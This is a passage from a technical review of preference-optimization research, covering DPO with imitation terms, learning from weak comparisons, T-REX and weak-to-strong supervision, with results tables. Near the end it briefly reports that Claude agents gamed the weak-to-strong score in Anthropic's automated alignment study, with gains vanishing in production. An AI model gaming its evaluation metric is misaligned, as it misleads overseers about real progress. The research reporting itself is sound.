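Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, tested an imitation term on open-ended chat. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on about 200,000 conversations, then trained it on UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 comparisons between responses from various other models. They tried five weights for the term, from 0.01 to 0.5. A weight of 0.03 scored best on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 questions with GPT-4's own.

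With that weight, the length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers, rose from 24.3% to 26.1%. The raw win rate stayed at 21.9%. The small gain may be due to chance, because the sampling error of a win rate near 25% on 805 questions is about 1.5 points, and the researchers chose the best of five weights using the same benchmark they reported.

A different change to DPO improved the same model more. For about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs, even a well-trained reference model gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. DPO measures progress relative to the reference model, so on these pairs its training signal weakens before the policy ranks the two responses correctly. HyPO, a method from Yuan and colleagues, treats the reference model as if it gave both responses in such pairs equal probability. Without any imitation, this raised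 the length-controlled win rate to 28.8% and the raw win rate to 28.5%. It also raised the share of held-out pairs that the policy ranked correctly from 55.9% to 60.4%, whereas the SFT term raised it only to 56.3%. The lack of imitation therefore doesn't seem to have been what limited DPO on this dataset.

Liu and colleagues, whose theorem derives the imitation term from caution about unseen responses, got slightly better chat results when they added the term. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback and a Gemma model of similar size on a smaller mixture of about 7,000 comparisons. For Mistral, the term raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 21.2% to 23.3% and the raw win rate from 17.3% to 21.0%. For Gemma, both rose by less than 0.2 points. GPT-4 also compared the models' answers to 150 held-out prompts and picked the version trained with the term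 56% of the time for Mistral and 54% for Gemma. With so few prompts, neither result is clearly different from an even split. But a small benefit on chat is plausible, because the models trained with the term scored higher in every comparison and Liu and colleagues chose the term's weight on separate prompts.

### What the weight means

Pang and colleagues used a weight of 1 on the imitation term, Yuan and colleagues 0.03, and Liu and colleagues 0.005. These weights aren't directly comparable, because some researchers average the log-probability over tokens and others sum it, which makes the term 200 times larger for a 200-token response. The strength of the DPO term also depends on $\beta$.

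A more useful comparison is how strongly each term pushes up the log-probability of the whole chosen response. At the start of training, DPO pushes with strength $\beta/2$. An SFT term with weight $\lambda$ pushes with strength $\lambda$ if it sums the token log-probabilities, or $\lambda/200$ if it averages them over a 200-token response.

| Loss | $\beta$ | Weight | Log-probability | Imitation push divided by DPO's upward push |
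|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | 0.1 | 1 | averaged | 0.10 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 0.01 | 0.03 | probably averaged | 0.03 |
| Liu and colleagues, Mistral | 0.01 | 0.005 | summed | 1 |

The imitation term has the strongest effect where its weight is smallest. The weights for mathematics and chat differ by a factor of 33, but by a factor of only about three once $\beta$ is taken into account. Similarly, Meta's weight of 0.2 for Llama 3 doesn't necessarily have a stronger effect than Liu and colleagues' 0.005.

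Two of the rows involve some interpretation. Yuan and colleagues print a formula with the summed log-probability, but they report that with a weight of 0.5, the weighted SFT loss started out about equal to the DPO loss. DPO's loss starts at $\log 2$, or 0.69, so the unweighted SFT loss must have been about 1.4, which is normal for a per-token average but far too low for a sum over a whole response. For Liu and colleagues, the table assumes that the weight multiplies the log-probability directly. In their theorem, $\beta$ multiplies it again, which would reduce the last figure from 1 to 0.01.

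The balance also shifts during training, because DPO's push fades once the model has learned a pair and the SFT term's doesn't. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) argue that if the SFT term is weighted heavily enough to repair DPO, it ends up dominating. They calculate that with $\beta = 0.1$ and a weight of 1, the imitation push on the chosen response is at least ten times DPO's. This holds for their formula, which sums the imitation loss over tokens, but not for Pang and colleagues' loss, which uses the same $\beta$ and weight but averages over tokens. For a 200-token solution, imitation there begins at a tenth of DPO's push and overtakes it only after $h_w - h_l$ reaches about 29, when the policy's ratio of chosen to rejected probability is $e^{29}$ times the reference model's. With Yuan and colleagues' settings, the crossover would come at about 418, so imitation stayed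 weaker for much longer.

To test the term under extreme overtraining, Cho and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback, at a learning rate at least 50 times that of their main experiments. DPO with NLL pushed the probability of the chosen responses towards 1. When asked to solve $X^2+3=12$, the resulting model produced an endless chain of meaningless fractions. The researchers say the NLL term pulled the model away from its reference, but plain DPO moved it even further, with a KL divergence of 372 against 347. The experiment still shows that an SFT term on a small set of responses doesn't keep a model close to its starting point.

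Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, instead shifted the balance between chosen and rejected responses by giving them separate values of $\beta$. They held the chosen value at 0.1 and lowered the rejected one. On a poetry-writing task, performance stopped improving reliably once the rejected value fell below 0.08. They suggest that with too little pressure against rejected responses, DPO starts to behave like SFT and generalises worse.

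### Methods with imitation built in

Several alternatives to DPO contain some form of imitation. DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a penalty only when the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. In the version that Cho and colleagues tested, the penalty makes the upward push on the chosen response six times the downward push on the rejected one. Once the chosen response is back above its starting probability, the loss is plain DPO again, whereas an NLL term keeps raising the response's probability throughout training.

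Cho and colleagues compared DPO, DPO with an added NLL term, and DPO-Positive on Qwen2.5 models, starting each from SFT on the chosen responses. After training on UltraFeedback, they measured how well the models followed instructions that a program can check, such as a limit on length. The smaller model scored 25.3 with DPO, 26.0 with NLL added and 26.5 with DPO-Positive. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 72.7, 73.5 and 72.5, in the same order. They ran each configuration only once, and differences this small could easily reverse in a second run.

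ORPO and CPO replace the reference model with an SFT term. SimPO uses neither, and it compares average log-probabilities per token so that length doesn't sway the result. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, CPO scored lower than SimPO on length-controlled AlpacaEval in all four settings. The gap was 14.2 points for a Mistral model trained from its base version and 3.5 points for one its developer had already tuned to follow instructions. For Llama-3, the gaps were 8.4 and 7.9 points.

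Mao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *As Simple as Fine-tuning*, tested models on chat and mathematics after training on chat comparisons. The models all received the same data, in which the chosen and rejected responses were those a reward model scored best and worst of five samples. The chat columns give length-controlled win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests.

| Method | SFT term | Llama-3-8B: chat | Llama-3-8B: GSM8K | Mistral-7B: chat | Mistral-7B: GSM8K |
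|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 33.9 | 78.5 | 19.2 | 42.7 |
| DPO | no | 60.4 | 70.5 | 29.8 | 42.2 |
| SimPO | no | 52.2 | 56.6 | 36.0 | 33.7 |
| KTO | no | 45.4 | 78.8 | 27.8 | 42.6 |
| ORPO | yes | 49.6 | 74.8 | 33.4 | 36.9 |
| SLiC-HF | yes | 49.1 | 66.6 | 28.9 | 43.6 |

For both models, a method without an SFT term got the best chat score. ORPO, which has an SFT term, reduced mathematical ability less than SimPO, which has none, as expected if the term helps preserve existing abilities. But KTO, which learns from responses individually labelled good or bad, also has no SFT term and caused no loss, while SLiC-HF has one and lowered Llama-3's maths score by twelve points. These methods also differ in other ways, including whether they use a reference model and how they treat length, so comparing them gives poor evidence about the imitation term. Tests that add the term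 to DPO and change nothing else give much better evidence.

### Why mathematics and chat might differ

Mao and colleagues explain the split by how similar the two responses in a pair are. Two solutions to a mathematics problem may differ in a single token. Suppose the model starts with equal probabilities for the right and wrong tokens, then learns to give the right one 0.8 and the wrong one 0.05. It now strongly favours the right token, but with $\beta = 0.1$ DPO still pushes at 86% of its original strength, because the difference in log-probability is only 2.8. DPO can keep lowering the probability of the rejected solution long after this is useful, and lower the probability of the text the two solutions share as well. An NLL term counteracts this. Chat responses usually differ in many places, so DPO's push weakens sooner and there is less damage to prevent. If this explanation is right,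 removing the near-identical pairs might work as well as adding an imitation term, as it did in Razin and colleagues' experiment with refusals. Pang and colleagues didn't test this.

The subject matter can't be the whole explanation. Cho and colleagues also trained their smaller model on UltraInteract, a ready-made set of comparisons between reasoning responses, and tested it on GSM8K. Adding NLL to DPO changed accuracy from 27.5% to 26.9%, so the term didn't improve accuracy on the benchmark where Pang and colleagues saw their largest gain. DPO-Positive reached 29.0%. The two experiments differ in model size and in who wrote the chosen solutions, since Pang and colleagues' model had written most of its own.

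There is good reason to expect authorship to matter, because imitating someone else's solutions can change a model more than imitating its own. If a model solves a problem 56% of the time, the distribution of its correct solutions has a KL divergence from the model of $-\ln 0.56$, or just 0.58 nats, because it is the model's own distribution with the wrong answers removed. Imitating those solutions changes little besides accuracy. A solution by someone else can be far less likely under the model, and imitating it also means learning that writer's wording, layout and habits. Consistent with this difference, when Pang and colleagues ran SFT on human-written solutions, the probability of the model's own correct solutions barely rose. They leave open whether the NLL term is needed when the responses come from elsewhere, such as from other models.

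Plain DPO also works better on pairs the model wrote itself, so the effect of who wrote the responses is hard to separate from the effect of imitation. Yan and colleagues trained two Baichuan2 models on mathematics with DPO alone and had GPT-4 grade the solutions. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the share of solutions with full marks rose from 32.2% to 37.1% when the model had written both responses in each pair. It reached only 32.9% when the chosen response was the dataset's own solution and the rejected one was the model's attempt, a common arrangement in industry. The pattern was weaker in the 33-billion-parameter model, where the share started at 44.5% and ended at 47.5% with the model's own pairs and 44.2% with the mixed pairs.

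One result from Liu and colleagues fits neither explanation well. They trained Gemma again on its mixture of general comparisons, whose responses other models had written, this time with an SFT term averaged over tokens at a weight of 0.2. GSM8K accuracy was 49.9% with the term and 45.3% without it. The term made almost no difference on the harder ARC questions or on basic programming problems. So the term can help with mathematics even when the model wrote none of the responses and little of the training data resembles the test.

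The remaining explanation is that the benefit of imitation depends on how much better the chosen response is than what the model usually writes. On GSM8K, every chosen solution had the right answer, while the untrained model was right 56% of the time, so imitating those solutions was bound to push it towards better answers. On ARC, the model was already right 78% of the time, and the NLL term added only two points to DPO. In a chat comparison, both responses may be worse than the model's typical answer. The SFT term then teaches the model to write worse, while the comparison still teaches it to prefer the better of the two. Neither Yuan and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report how their chosen responses compare with the model's own answers, so this may or may not explain the weak results on chat.

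An experiment could decide between these explanations by training models on each combination of task type and source of chosen responses, with and without the imitation term. None of these researchers ran such an experiment. They also never tested the term on chosen responses they knew to be worse than the model's usual output, where imitation should do the most harm.

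## Experiments that vary how good the examples are

Other researchers have deliberately trained on examples they knew to be poor, to see whether the learner would end up better than its material.

### Learning a game from poor players

Brown, Goo and colleagues introduced T-REX, a method that learns from demonstrations ranked from worst to best, in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019). For each of eight Atari games, they recorded 12 playthroughs by partly trained agents and ranked them by score, which gave 66 pairwise comparisons.

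T-REX trains a neural network to assign a reward to each moment of play, so that higher-ranked recordings receive a higher total reward. It uses the Bradley–Terry loss, with the total reward as the score. Because 66 comparisons are few for a network whose only input is pixels, the researchers cut the recordings into short clips and, for most games, trained on 6,000 pairs of clips. They hid the on-screen score so that the network couldn't base its rewards on it. They then trained an agent to play by reinforcement learning on this reward, without having it copy the recordings.

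| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Imitation of the same recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 13 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 150 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 88 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled that demonstration's score in four. Imitation did worse than the *average* demonstration in all eight. The scores are from the best of three training runs, but most of the gaps are too large for that to matter.

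In five games, the learned reward tracked the true score well beyond the range of the demonstrations. It did not in Q*bert, where the agent got a huge score by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that appeared in none of the demonstrations. The learned reward also extrapolated poorly on Hero, a maze game with several objectives, and the agent scored zero. An agent that follows a learned reward, with nothing to keep it close to the demonstrations, can score far above or far below them.

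Better demonstrations still helped. In the poorest set of recordings of a simulated running robot, the robot covered a distance of at most 12.5, and T-REX trained on that set reached 46.9. In the best set, the robot covered at most 89.9, and T-REX reached 143.4. The poorest recordings showed the robot crawling. T-REX extended the improvement visible in them and learned to crawl faster, but it did not discover a better way to move.

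With recordings of human novices, T-REX beat the best player in three of five games but failed in the other two, Montezuma's Revenge and Ms. Pac-Man. These tests ranked the recordings by their true scores. Crowd workers ranked recordings of the agents less accurately, but T-REX trained on their rankings still beat the best demonstration in five of eight games.

In a follow-up, *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) removed the need for people to rank demonstrations. They first trained a policy to copy unranked demonstrations. They then made it act at random more and more often, and ranked the less random runs above the more random ones. Anything that becomes rarer as the randomness increases is probably something the demonstrator was trying to achieve. The resulting agents could also outperform the demonstrator by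 a wide margin.

According to the same paper, such an improvement is guaranteed if the demonstrator's shortfall from the best possible performance is larger than the combined loss from errors in the learned reward and imperfect optimisation. An expert has almost no shortfall, so the condition is much harder to meet with expert demonstrations than with poor ones.

### Weak answers over weaker ones

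In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to language models. They hypothesize that a model can improve from comparisons whose chosen responses are no better than its own, as long as the chosen responses are better than the rejected ones. They call this quality gap the "delta."

The researchers removed from UltraFeedback every response from a model rated close to or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They then trained two Llama models on the remaining data, either by SFT on the chosen responses or by DPO on the pairs. In a second test, the chosen responses were the 8-billion-parameter model's own answers to 50,000 prompts, and the rejected ones came from the 3-billion-parameter model. The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks.

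| Model | Comparisons | Before | SFT on chosen | DPO | DPO, labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | Weaker models' responses | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 | – |
| Llama 8B | Weaker models' responses | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 | – |
| Llama 8B | Its own answers over the 3B model's | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 | 63.2 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the chosen responses lowered the larger model's score by 7.8 points, while training it to prefer those same responses to worse ones raised its score by 0.6 points. The drop is the more secure finding because it is much larger. On AlpacaEval, SFT cut the win rate from 24.9% to 8.9%.

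The gains in the second test are also small, but the design is cleaner because the model had written all the chosen responses itself, so none could be better than what it already produced. Seven of the eight benchmark scores still rose. Reversing the labels lowered the average, so the gain did not come merely from running DPO.

Geng and colleagues then tried the method at a realistic scale, using Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe for post-training. Its developers had used strong models, including some with 70 billion parameters or more, to answer 271,000 prompts, and GPT-4o had scored the answers at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT. They replaced every chosen response with one from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and every rejected response with one from the 1.5-billion-parameter version, without checking which response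 was better.

DPO on these pairs raised the average score on eleven benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data. The result held for a second starting model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, whose average rose from 50.0 to 55.0 with these pairs and to 54.8 with its developers' own data.

The chosen model's average, 57.5, was almost the same as the student's. But the averages hide large differences between benchmarks.

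| Benchmark | Student before | Chosen model (3B) | Rejected model (1.5B) | Student after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 71.3 | 64.0 | 44.2 | 78.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 12.2 | 17.8 | 7.2 | 36.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.0 | 77.7 | 66.2 | 83.4 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 31.2 | 63.1 | 41.6 | 42.6 |
| BBH (general reasoning) | 69.2 | 57.6 | 45.9 | 69.4 |
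| PopQA (facts) | 29.6 | 15.7 | 15.4 | 31.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 86.2 | 90.5 | 83.0 | 84.4 |

On MATH, even the rejected model was better than the student, so the student's 11-point gain doesn't show learning from weak data. IFEval gives the best support for the hypothesis, since the student gained 7 points even though the chosen model was 7 points worse than it. On chat, the student finished far above both models. On general reasoning, where the chosen model was much worse, the student's score hardly changed.

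Another pair of models gives a cleaner example in mathematics. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 75.7 on GSM8K, slightly below the student. Using DPO to train the student to prefer the 3B model's answers over those of a 1-billion-parameter model from the same family raised the student's score to 81.5.

### How large a gap, and how good a chosen response

Qwen2.5 comes in seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, which makes 21 pairs. Geng and colleagues built a dataset from each pair, treating the larger model's response as chosen. They had GPT-4o rate each model's responses from 1 to 5. The student's final performance rose with the average gap in ratings until the gap reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data fitted the same curve, although its chosen responses had an average rating of 4.44, compared with 3.98 for responses from the 3-billion-parameter model.

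SFT helped only when the responses came from a model stronger than the student, and it helped more the stronger that model was. DPO gave a gain of 2.1 points even when the chosen responses came from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which averaged 11.4 points below the student. The gain grew as the chosen responses improved, but only slightly once they were about as good as the student's own. DPO with chosen responses from the 3-billion-parameter model beat SFT on responses from the 72-billion-parameter model. However, the student had already been through SFT on strong data, which probably left less to gain from more SFT.

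Two of the 21 datasets made the student worse. Both paired chosen responses from the 72-billion-parameter model with rejected responses from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. During training, the student gave lower and lower probability to both responses, which is likelihood displacement. Geng and colleagues suggest that when both responses are much better than what the student writes, lowering their probability removes good behaviour. An imitation term ought to help here, because the chosen response is well worth copying, but they didn't test one.

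*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) takes nearly the opposite view of what the gap does. It argues that a model trained with DPO can't be expected to write much better than the chosen responses, and that a wide gap helps mainly because it tends to come with better chosen responses. Both sides agree that making the rejected response worse eventually stops helping.

The confounding it describes is real, since a larger chosen model in the 21 datasets usually meant both a wider gap and a better chosen response. But its account does not easily explain why the student gained on IFEval by learning to prefer a worse model's answers, or the results of an experiment in which Geng and colleagues set the "quality" of every response exactly.

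### From three headings to eighty-one

In this experiment, quality meant the number of sections with bold headings in a response. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9.

| Training | Sections per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on responses with 9 sections | 24.6 |
| SFT on responses with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| SFT on responses with 2 sections | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 sections over 2 | 81.1 |
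| DPO, 2 sections over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 sections over 3 | 6.1 |

No response in the 3-over-2 data had more than three sections, which is fewer than the model already wrote before training on it. After training, the model turned nearly every word into a heading. The comparisons favored more sections without showing where to stop.

This is an example of over-optimization, since headings aren't what users really wanted. It happened even though all the labels in the data were correct by the definition in use. The DPO loss included a reference model, but, as the theory of the loss predicts, this didn't keep the output close to where it started. Imitation is safer here, though it isn't exact either, since SFT on examples with nine sections produced outputs with almost 25.

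### Why two poor teachers can help a better student

Geng and colleagues analysed logistic regression, a much simpler learner, to explain how the gap can be enough. Each input is a random point in $d$-dimensional space, and its correct label depends on which side of a hidden boundary it falls on. A model is a direction in that space. If $\alpha$ is the cosine of the angle between the model's direction and the true direction, the model's accuracy is $1-\arccos(\alpha)/\pi$.

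Suppose the student has a cosine of $\alpha_0 = 0.8$ and is therefore 79.5% accurate. The better teacher has $\alpha_c = 0.5$, or 66.7% accuracy, and the worse one has $\alpha_r = 0.3$, or 59.7%. With enough data, imitating the better teacher would lower the student's accuracy to 66.7%.

Preference training instead raises the probability of the better teacher's label and lowers the probability of the worse teacher's label. When the teachers agree, these two effects cancel, so the student learns only from disagreements. If the teachers make errors independently, they disagree on 45% of inputs, and the better teacher is right in only 58% of those cases.

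That is still enough to move the student towards the truth. The average update moves it along $v=\theta_c-\theta_r$, where $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ are the better and worse teachers' directions, each scaled to length one. The component of $v$ towards the truth is $0.5-0.3=0.2$. This component is positive whenever one teacher is better than the other, even if both are bad.

But $v$ also contains the teachers' errors. A small step along it improves the student when

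$$\kappa=(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)-\alpha_0\,\langle e_0,e_v\rangle>0$$

where $e_0$ and $e_v$ are the parts of the student's direction and of $v$ at right angles to the truth. The first term is the useful signal, here $0.2\times0.36=0.072$. The second is noise, which does harm when the teachers' errors reinforce the student's own.

With unrelated teachers, the noise could be as large as 0.62, more than eight times the signal. But two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so the noise is typically about 0.06 in 100 dimensions and 0.014 in 2,000. If the teachers are drawn at random with these accuracies, about 88% of pairs would help the student in 100 dimensions, and practically all would in 2,000.

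The signal approaches zero as the student nears perfect accuracy. For a student with a cosine of 0.99, which is 95.5% accurate, the signal falls to $0.2\times0.02=0.004$, about the same as the typical noise in 2,000 dimensions. The signal shrinks in proportion to $1-\alpha_0^2$, but the noise shrinks only in proportion to $\sqrt{1-\alpha_0^2}$, so the teachers' errors more easily outweigh the gap between them as the student improves.

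The theorem proves that the student improves, but the improvement it guarantees is very small. In the first example, with the noise at exactly zero, the best possible step raises accuracy from 79.5% to 79.6%, and a step twice as long cancels the gain. Training indefinitely would turn the student towards $v$, which is 55% accurate, worse than either teacher. Real language models gained several points, so the theorem can't explain the size of the effect. It does show that moving in a correct direction helps only for a limited distance, which is a reason to stop early or keep an anchor. The simplified loss in the proof has no reference model, and its push doesn't fade as DPO's does, so the proof overstates how easily training goes too far.

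### When the gap is mostly style

The theorem's most doubtful assumption is that, apart from their accuracy, the teachers differ only at random. Real models also differ in systematic habits, such as how long they write and how they format an answer. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) tested how these habits affect data from a single pair of models.

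The researchers started with a set of comparisons made for OLMo2-1B-SFT. Many models had written the responses, and another model had ranked them. The researchers then replaced these responses with ones from just two models in the same family, one larger and one smaller. They repeated this for several pairs from the Qwen3, OLMo2 and Gemma2 families.

| Training data for OLMo2-1B-SFT | IFEval | TruthfulQA | MATH-500 | GSM8K | Average |
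|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many models, ranked by a judge | +7.79 | +4.53 | +0.60 | +6.29 | +4.80 |
| One pair of models, average over pairs | −0.31 | +0.34 | −1.12 | +0.50 | −0.14 |

Six other models, with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, each improved on average when trained on the diverse data. When they were trained to prefer Qwen3-4B's responses over Qwen3-0.6B's, three got worse and the other three improved little or not at all.

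Curci and colleagues trace the failure to features that reveal which model wrote a response. Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%. If the models write independently, a rule that sees only bullet points can identify the chosen response with accuracy

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|0.8-0.3|=75\%$$

Collecting more data from the same pair of models doesn't reduce this figure. With many models, the model with more bullet points in a comparison is sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected, so bullet points become less informative, unless better models generally use more of them.

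Qwen3-4B wrote the longer response in 82% of pairs, while in the original data the chosen response was longer in only 55%. The OLMo2 model pairs produced responses of almost equal length, but for one of these model pairs, a simple classifier could still separate chosen from rejected answers to mathematics problems using formatting alone. Given a random chosen response and a random rejected one, it scored the chosen one higher 83% of the time, and for another pair of models it did so 100% of the time. During training on single-pair data, the policies became much better at ranking chosen responses above rejected ones but did not improve on benchmarks, as one would expect if they had learned the style. The bold-headings experiment shows how much DPO can amplify such a feature.

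The diverse data in the table also had a judge, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of diversity from the effect of judging. To separate them, Curci and colleagues took responses from nine models, sorted the models into three tiers by benchmark scores, and always treated the response from the higher tier as chosen. This method used no judge, and it improved on the average single pair for three of the four models they trained. For example, the gain for Gemma2-2B rose from 0.82 to 2.00 points. All four models remained well below what the judged data achieved, so diversity seems to account for only part of the advantage.

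These results conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, who found that data from a single pair of models worked as well as judged data. Curci and colleagues did not test the pair that Geng and colleagues used successfully, Qwen2.5-3B over Qwen2.5-1.5B, and they trained different students on different prompts, so the reason for the conflict is unknown. The open model Olmo 3's developers combined single-pair and judged data and found that the two complemented each other.

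### Search and reasoning

In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B using pairs of weaker models from several families. For reasoning, three pairs answered 7,473 school mathematics problems, and training on their answers raised Qwen3-8B's average on four benchmarks from 72.5 to between 73.3 and 77.2, depending on the pair. For search, which requires looking up facts over several steps, using four pairs raised the average from 50.7 to between 50.9 and 53.7.

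A fifth search pair lowered the score by 1.3 points on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions. The pair came from ZeroSearch, a family of models that learn to search using another language model as a simulated search engine. Sun and colleagues suspect that the larger and smaller models trained against simulations of different difficulty, and so differed in kind as well as in quality. A second family trained without a real search engine failed in a similar way. Model size therefore did not reliably predict whether a pair would be useful, even within one family.

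In the search task, the agent has to write its queries in a strict format, and plain DPO reduced the share of correctly formatted outputs from 97% to 83%. Sun and colleagues switched to ORPO, which includes an SFT term, and the share returned to 97%. They had already removed badly formatted responses from the chosen set. SFT alone on one pair's chosen responses left the student worse than before, so those responses were bad examples of searching but good examples of formatting. With the SFT term, the student kept both the format and the gains from the comparisons. ORPO also differs from DPO in other ways, but the case shows that a response can be worth copying for its format even when it is a bad example of the task itself.

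Mixing the pairs into one dataset didn't produce the benefit that Curci and colleagues would predict. For reasoning, training on all three pairs together gave 74.9, about the average of the three separate results. Training a separate small set of added weights on each pair and then merging the sets gave 79.3.

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Nemotron-8B, a model that already produces long chains of reasoning, on mathematics problems. SFT made the model worse when the solutions came from s1-7B, a weaker 7-billion-parameter model, and better when they came from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. With DPO, training it to prefer s1-7B's solutions to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family worked about as well as training it to prefer DeepSeek-R1's correct solutions to its incorrect ones.

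They then kept the 3-billion-parameter model as the source of rejected solutions and used increasingly capable models for the chosen ones. Performance on mathematics hardly changed, but performance on science and programming, which the training data didn't cover, improved steadily. They conclude that the wider gap between chosen and rejected solutions caused the improvement, but the higher quality of the chosen solutions could also explain it, since both increased together.

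Lee and colleagues also had a single model write all the solutions and trained on every combination of correct and incorrect answers. Training the model to prefer correct solutions over incorrect ones gave the best result, raising its mathematics score from about 71.1 to 73.0. But training it to prefer *incorrect* solutions over correct ones also improved it, which is harder to explain. They conclude that much of the signal is in the quality of the reasoning and not in the final answer. If the gap between the solutions drives the learning, though, reversing the labels ought to do harm, as it did for Geng and colleagues. So part of the gain may have nothing to do with which solution is better.

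One test gives the first explanation some support. A model rated each solution on five aspects of its reasoning, and training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest gap in ratings matched or beat training on all 16,500. The most reliable criterion was whether each step followed from the one before.

### When a stronger teacher is available

All of these results concern examples that are no better, or not much better, than the learner. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) studied cases where a far stronger model is available and can either write answers or judge them.

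The researchers took pre-trained models, including Llama, Mistral and Yi, that had not yet learned to follow instructions. They used about 46,000 prompts whose existing answers came from GPT-3.5. Following a standard recipe at the time, they ran SFT on the answers to 10% of the prompts, then DPO on the remaining prompts with GPT-4 as the judge. For most models, this improved the win rate on AlpacaEval by more than ten percentage points over SFT on GPT-3.5's answers alone.

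They then had GPT-4 write the answers instead of judging them. Plain SFT on those answers matched or beat the two-stage recipe for every model. When the two-stage recipe also started from GPT-4's answers, the comparisons added little or nothing. The results were similar with Claude in GPT-4's place. The test should have favoured comparisons, since the model that judged the training pairs also judged the final evaluation. Much of the benefit developers had credited to AI feedback therefore came from GPT-4 making up for GPT-3.5's weaker examples.

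A toy problem shows how this can happen. There are 100 possible actions, and the teacher usually picks ones near the 80th percentile of reward, while the student picks ones near the 40th. Sharma and colleagues gave one learner 500,000 of the teacher's actions to imitate and gave a second learner 500,000 correctly labelled pairs of the student's actions. The learner that imitated the teacher earned more reward. The comparisons improved the student, but they contained almost none of the best actions. Answer D raised the same problem, because a judge would prefer it but the policy never produces it. The difference here is that a demonstrator can write the better answer.

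In the experiments with real models, one response in each pair came from the teacher, so lack of exposure to good answers can't be the whole explanation there. The student model seemed to matter more. Mistral 7B reached a win rate of 71.1% when trained on comparisons that included its own responses, and 68.5% when Llama 7B's responses replaced them. Llama 7B reached 45.0% with its own responses and only 47.6% with Mistral's.

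Sharma and colleagues warn against applying their conclusion to human feedback. People who write thousands of answers may lack the time, knowledge or motivation to write the kind they would prefer to read. Their judgments then reflect a higher standard than their examples. A strong language model asked to write an answer usually does about as well as it can, so that gap is smaller. Comparisons can also lose their efficiency advantage when a model is the judge, because reading two full answers can take more computation than writing one.

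Differences in the models' earlier training may explain why these results differ from the finding that DPO on a small model's answers beat SFT on a much larger model's. The models that Sharma and colleagues trained still had almost everything to learn about following instructions, and they could learn this from a strong teacher's answers. Tülu-3-8B-SFT had already learned from such answers, so more of them added little, while comparisons could still improve it. Neither experiment tested both methods on the same model before and after it had learned from such answers, so we don't know how much of the difference is due to earlier training.

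## Experiments in which both examples and judgments are unreliable

Geng and colleagues could easily rank the two responses in each weak pair because they had a larger model write one and a smaller model write the other, and ranked the larger model's response higher. Developers don't have an equally easy way to rank responses on a task that is too hard for its supervisors, since the people who write the examples and the people who judge the answers are both likely to make mistakes.

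### Weak supervisors and stronger students

These tasks are hard to study because researchers need the right answers to score the result. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by using a small model in place of the fallible human. A larger model learns from the small model's labels, on tasks whose true answers the researchers know. The larger model usually ends up more accurate than the small one. On language tasks, GPT-4 performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised it and an extra loss term encouraged it to stick to its own confident predictions.

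Researchers usually express the result as the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student trained on weak labels}-\text{weak supervisor}}{\text{student trained on true labels}-\text{weak supervisor}}$$

A value of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and 1 means the supervisor's errors cost it nothing.

A high PGR on one dataset may not carry over to other settings. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, the teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and the student was one with 4 billion. Two researchers spent a week tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. A team of Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked for five more days and reached 0.97. But the agents also gamed the score in ways Anthropic had not anticipated, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains vanished in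 production. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tests for a similar problem in reward models that learn from a weaker model's comparisons, using preferences that differ from those in training.

### Adding flawed comparisons

Burns and colleagues studied classification, where the student only has to pick a label. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) extended the set-up to written answers and to both stages of post-training.

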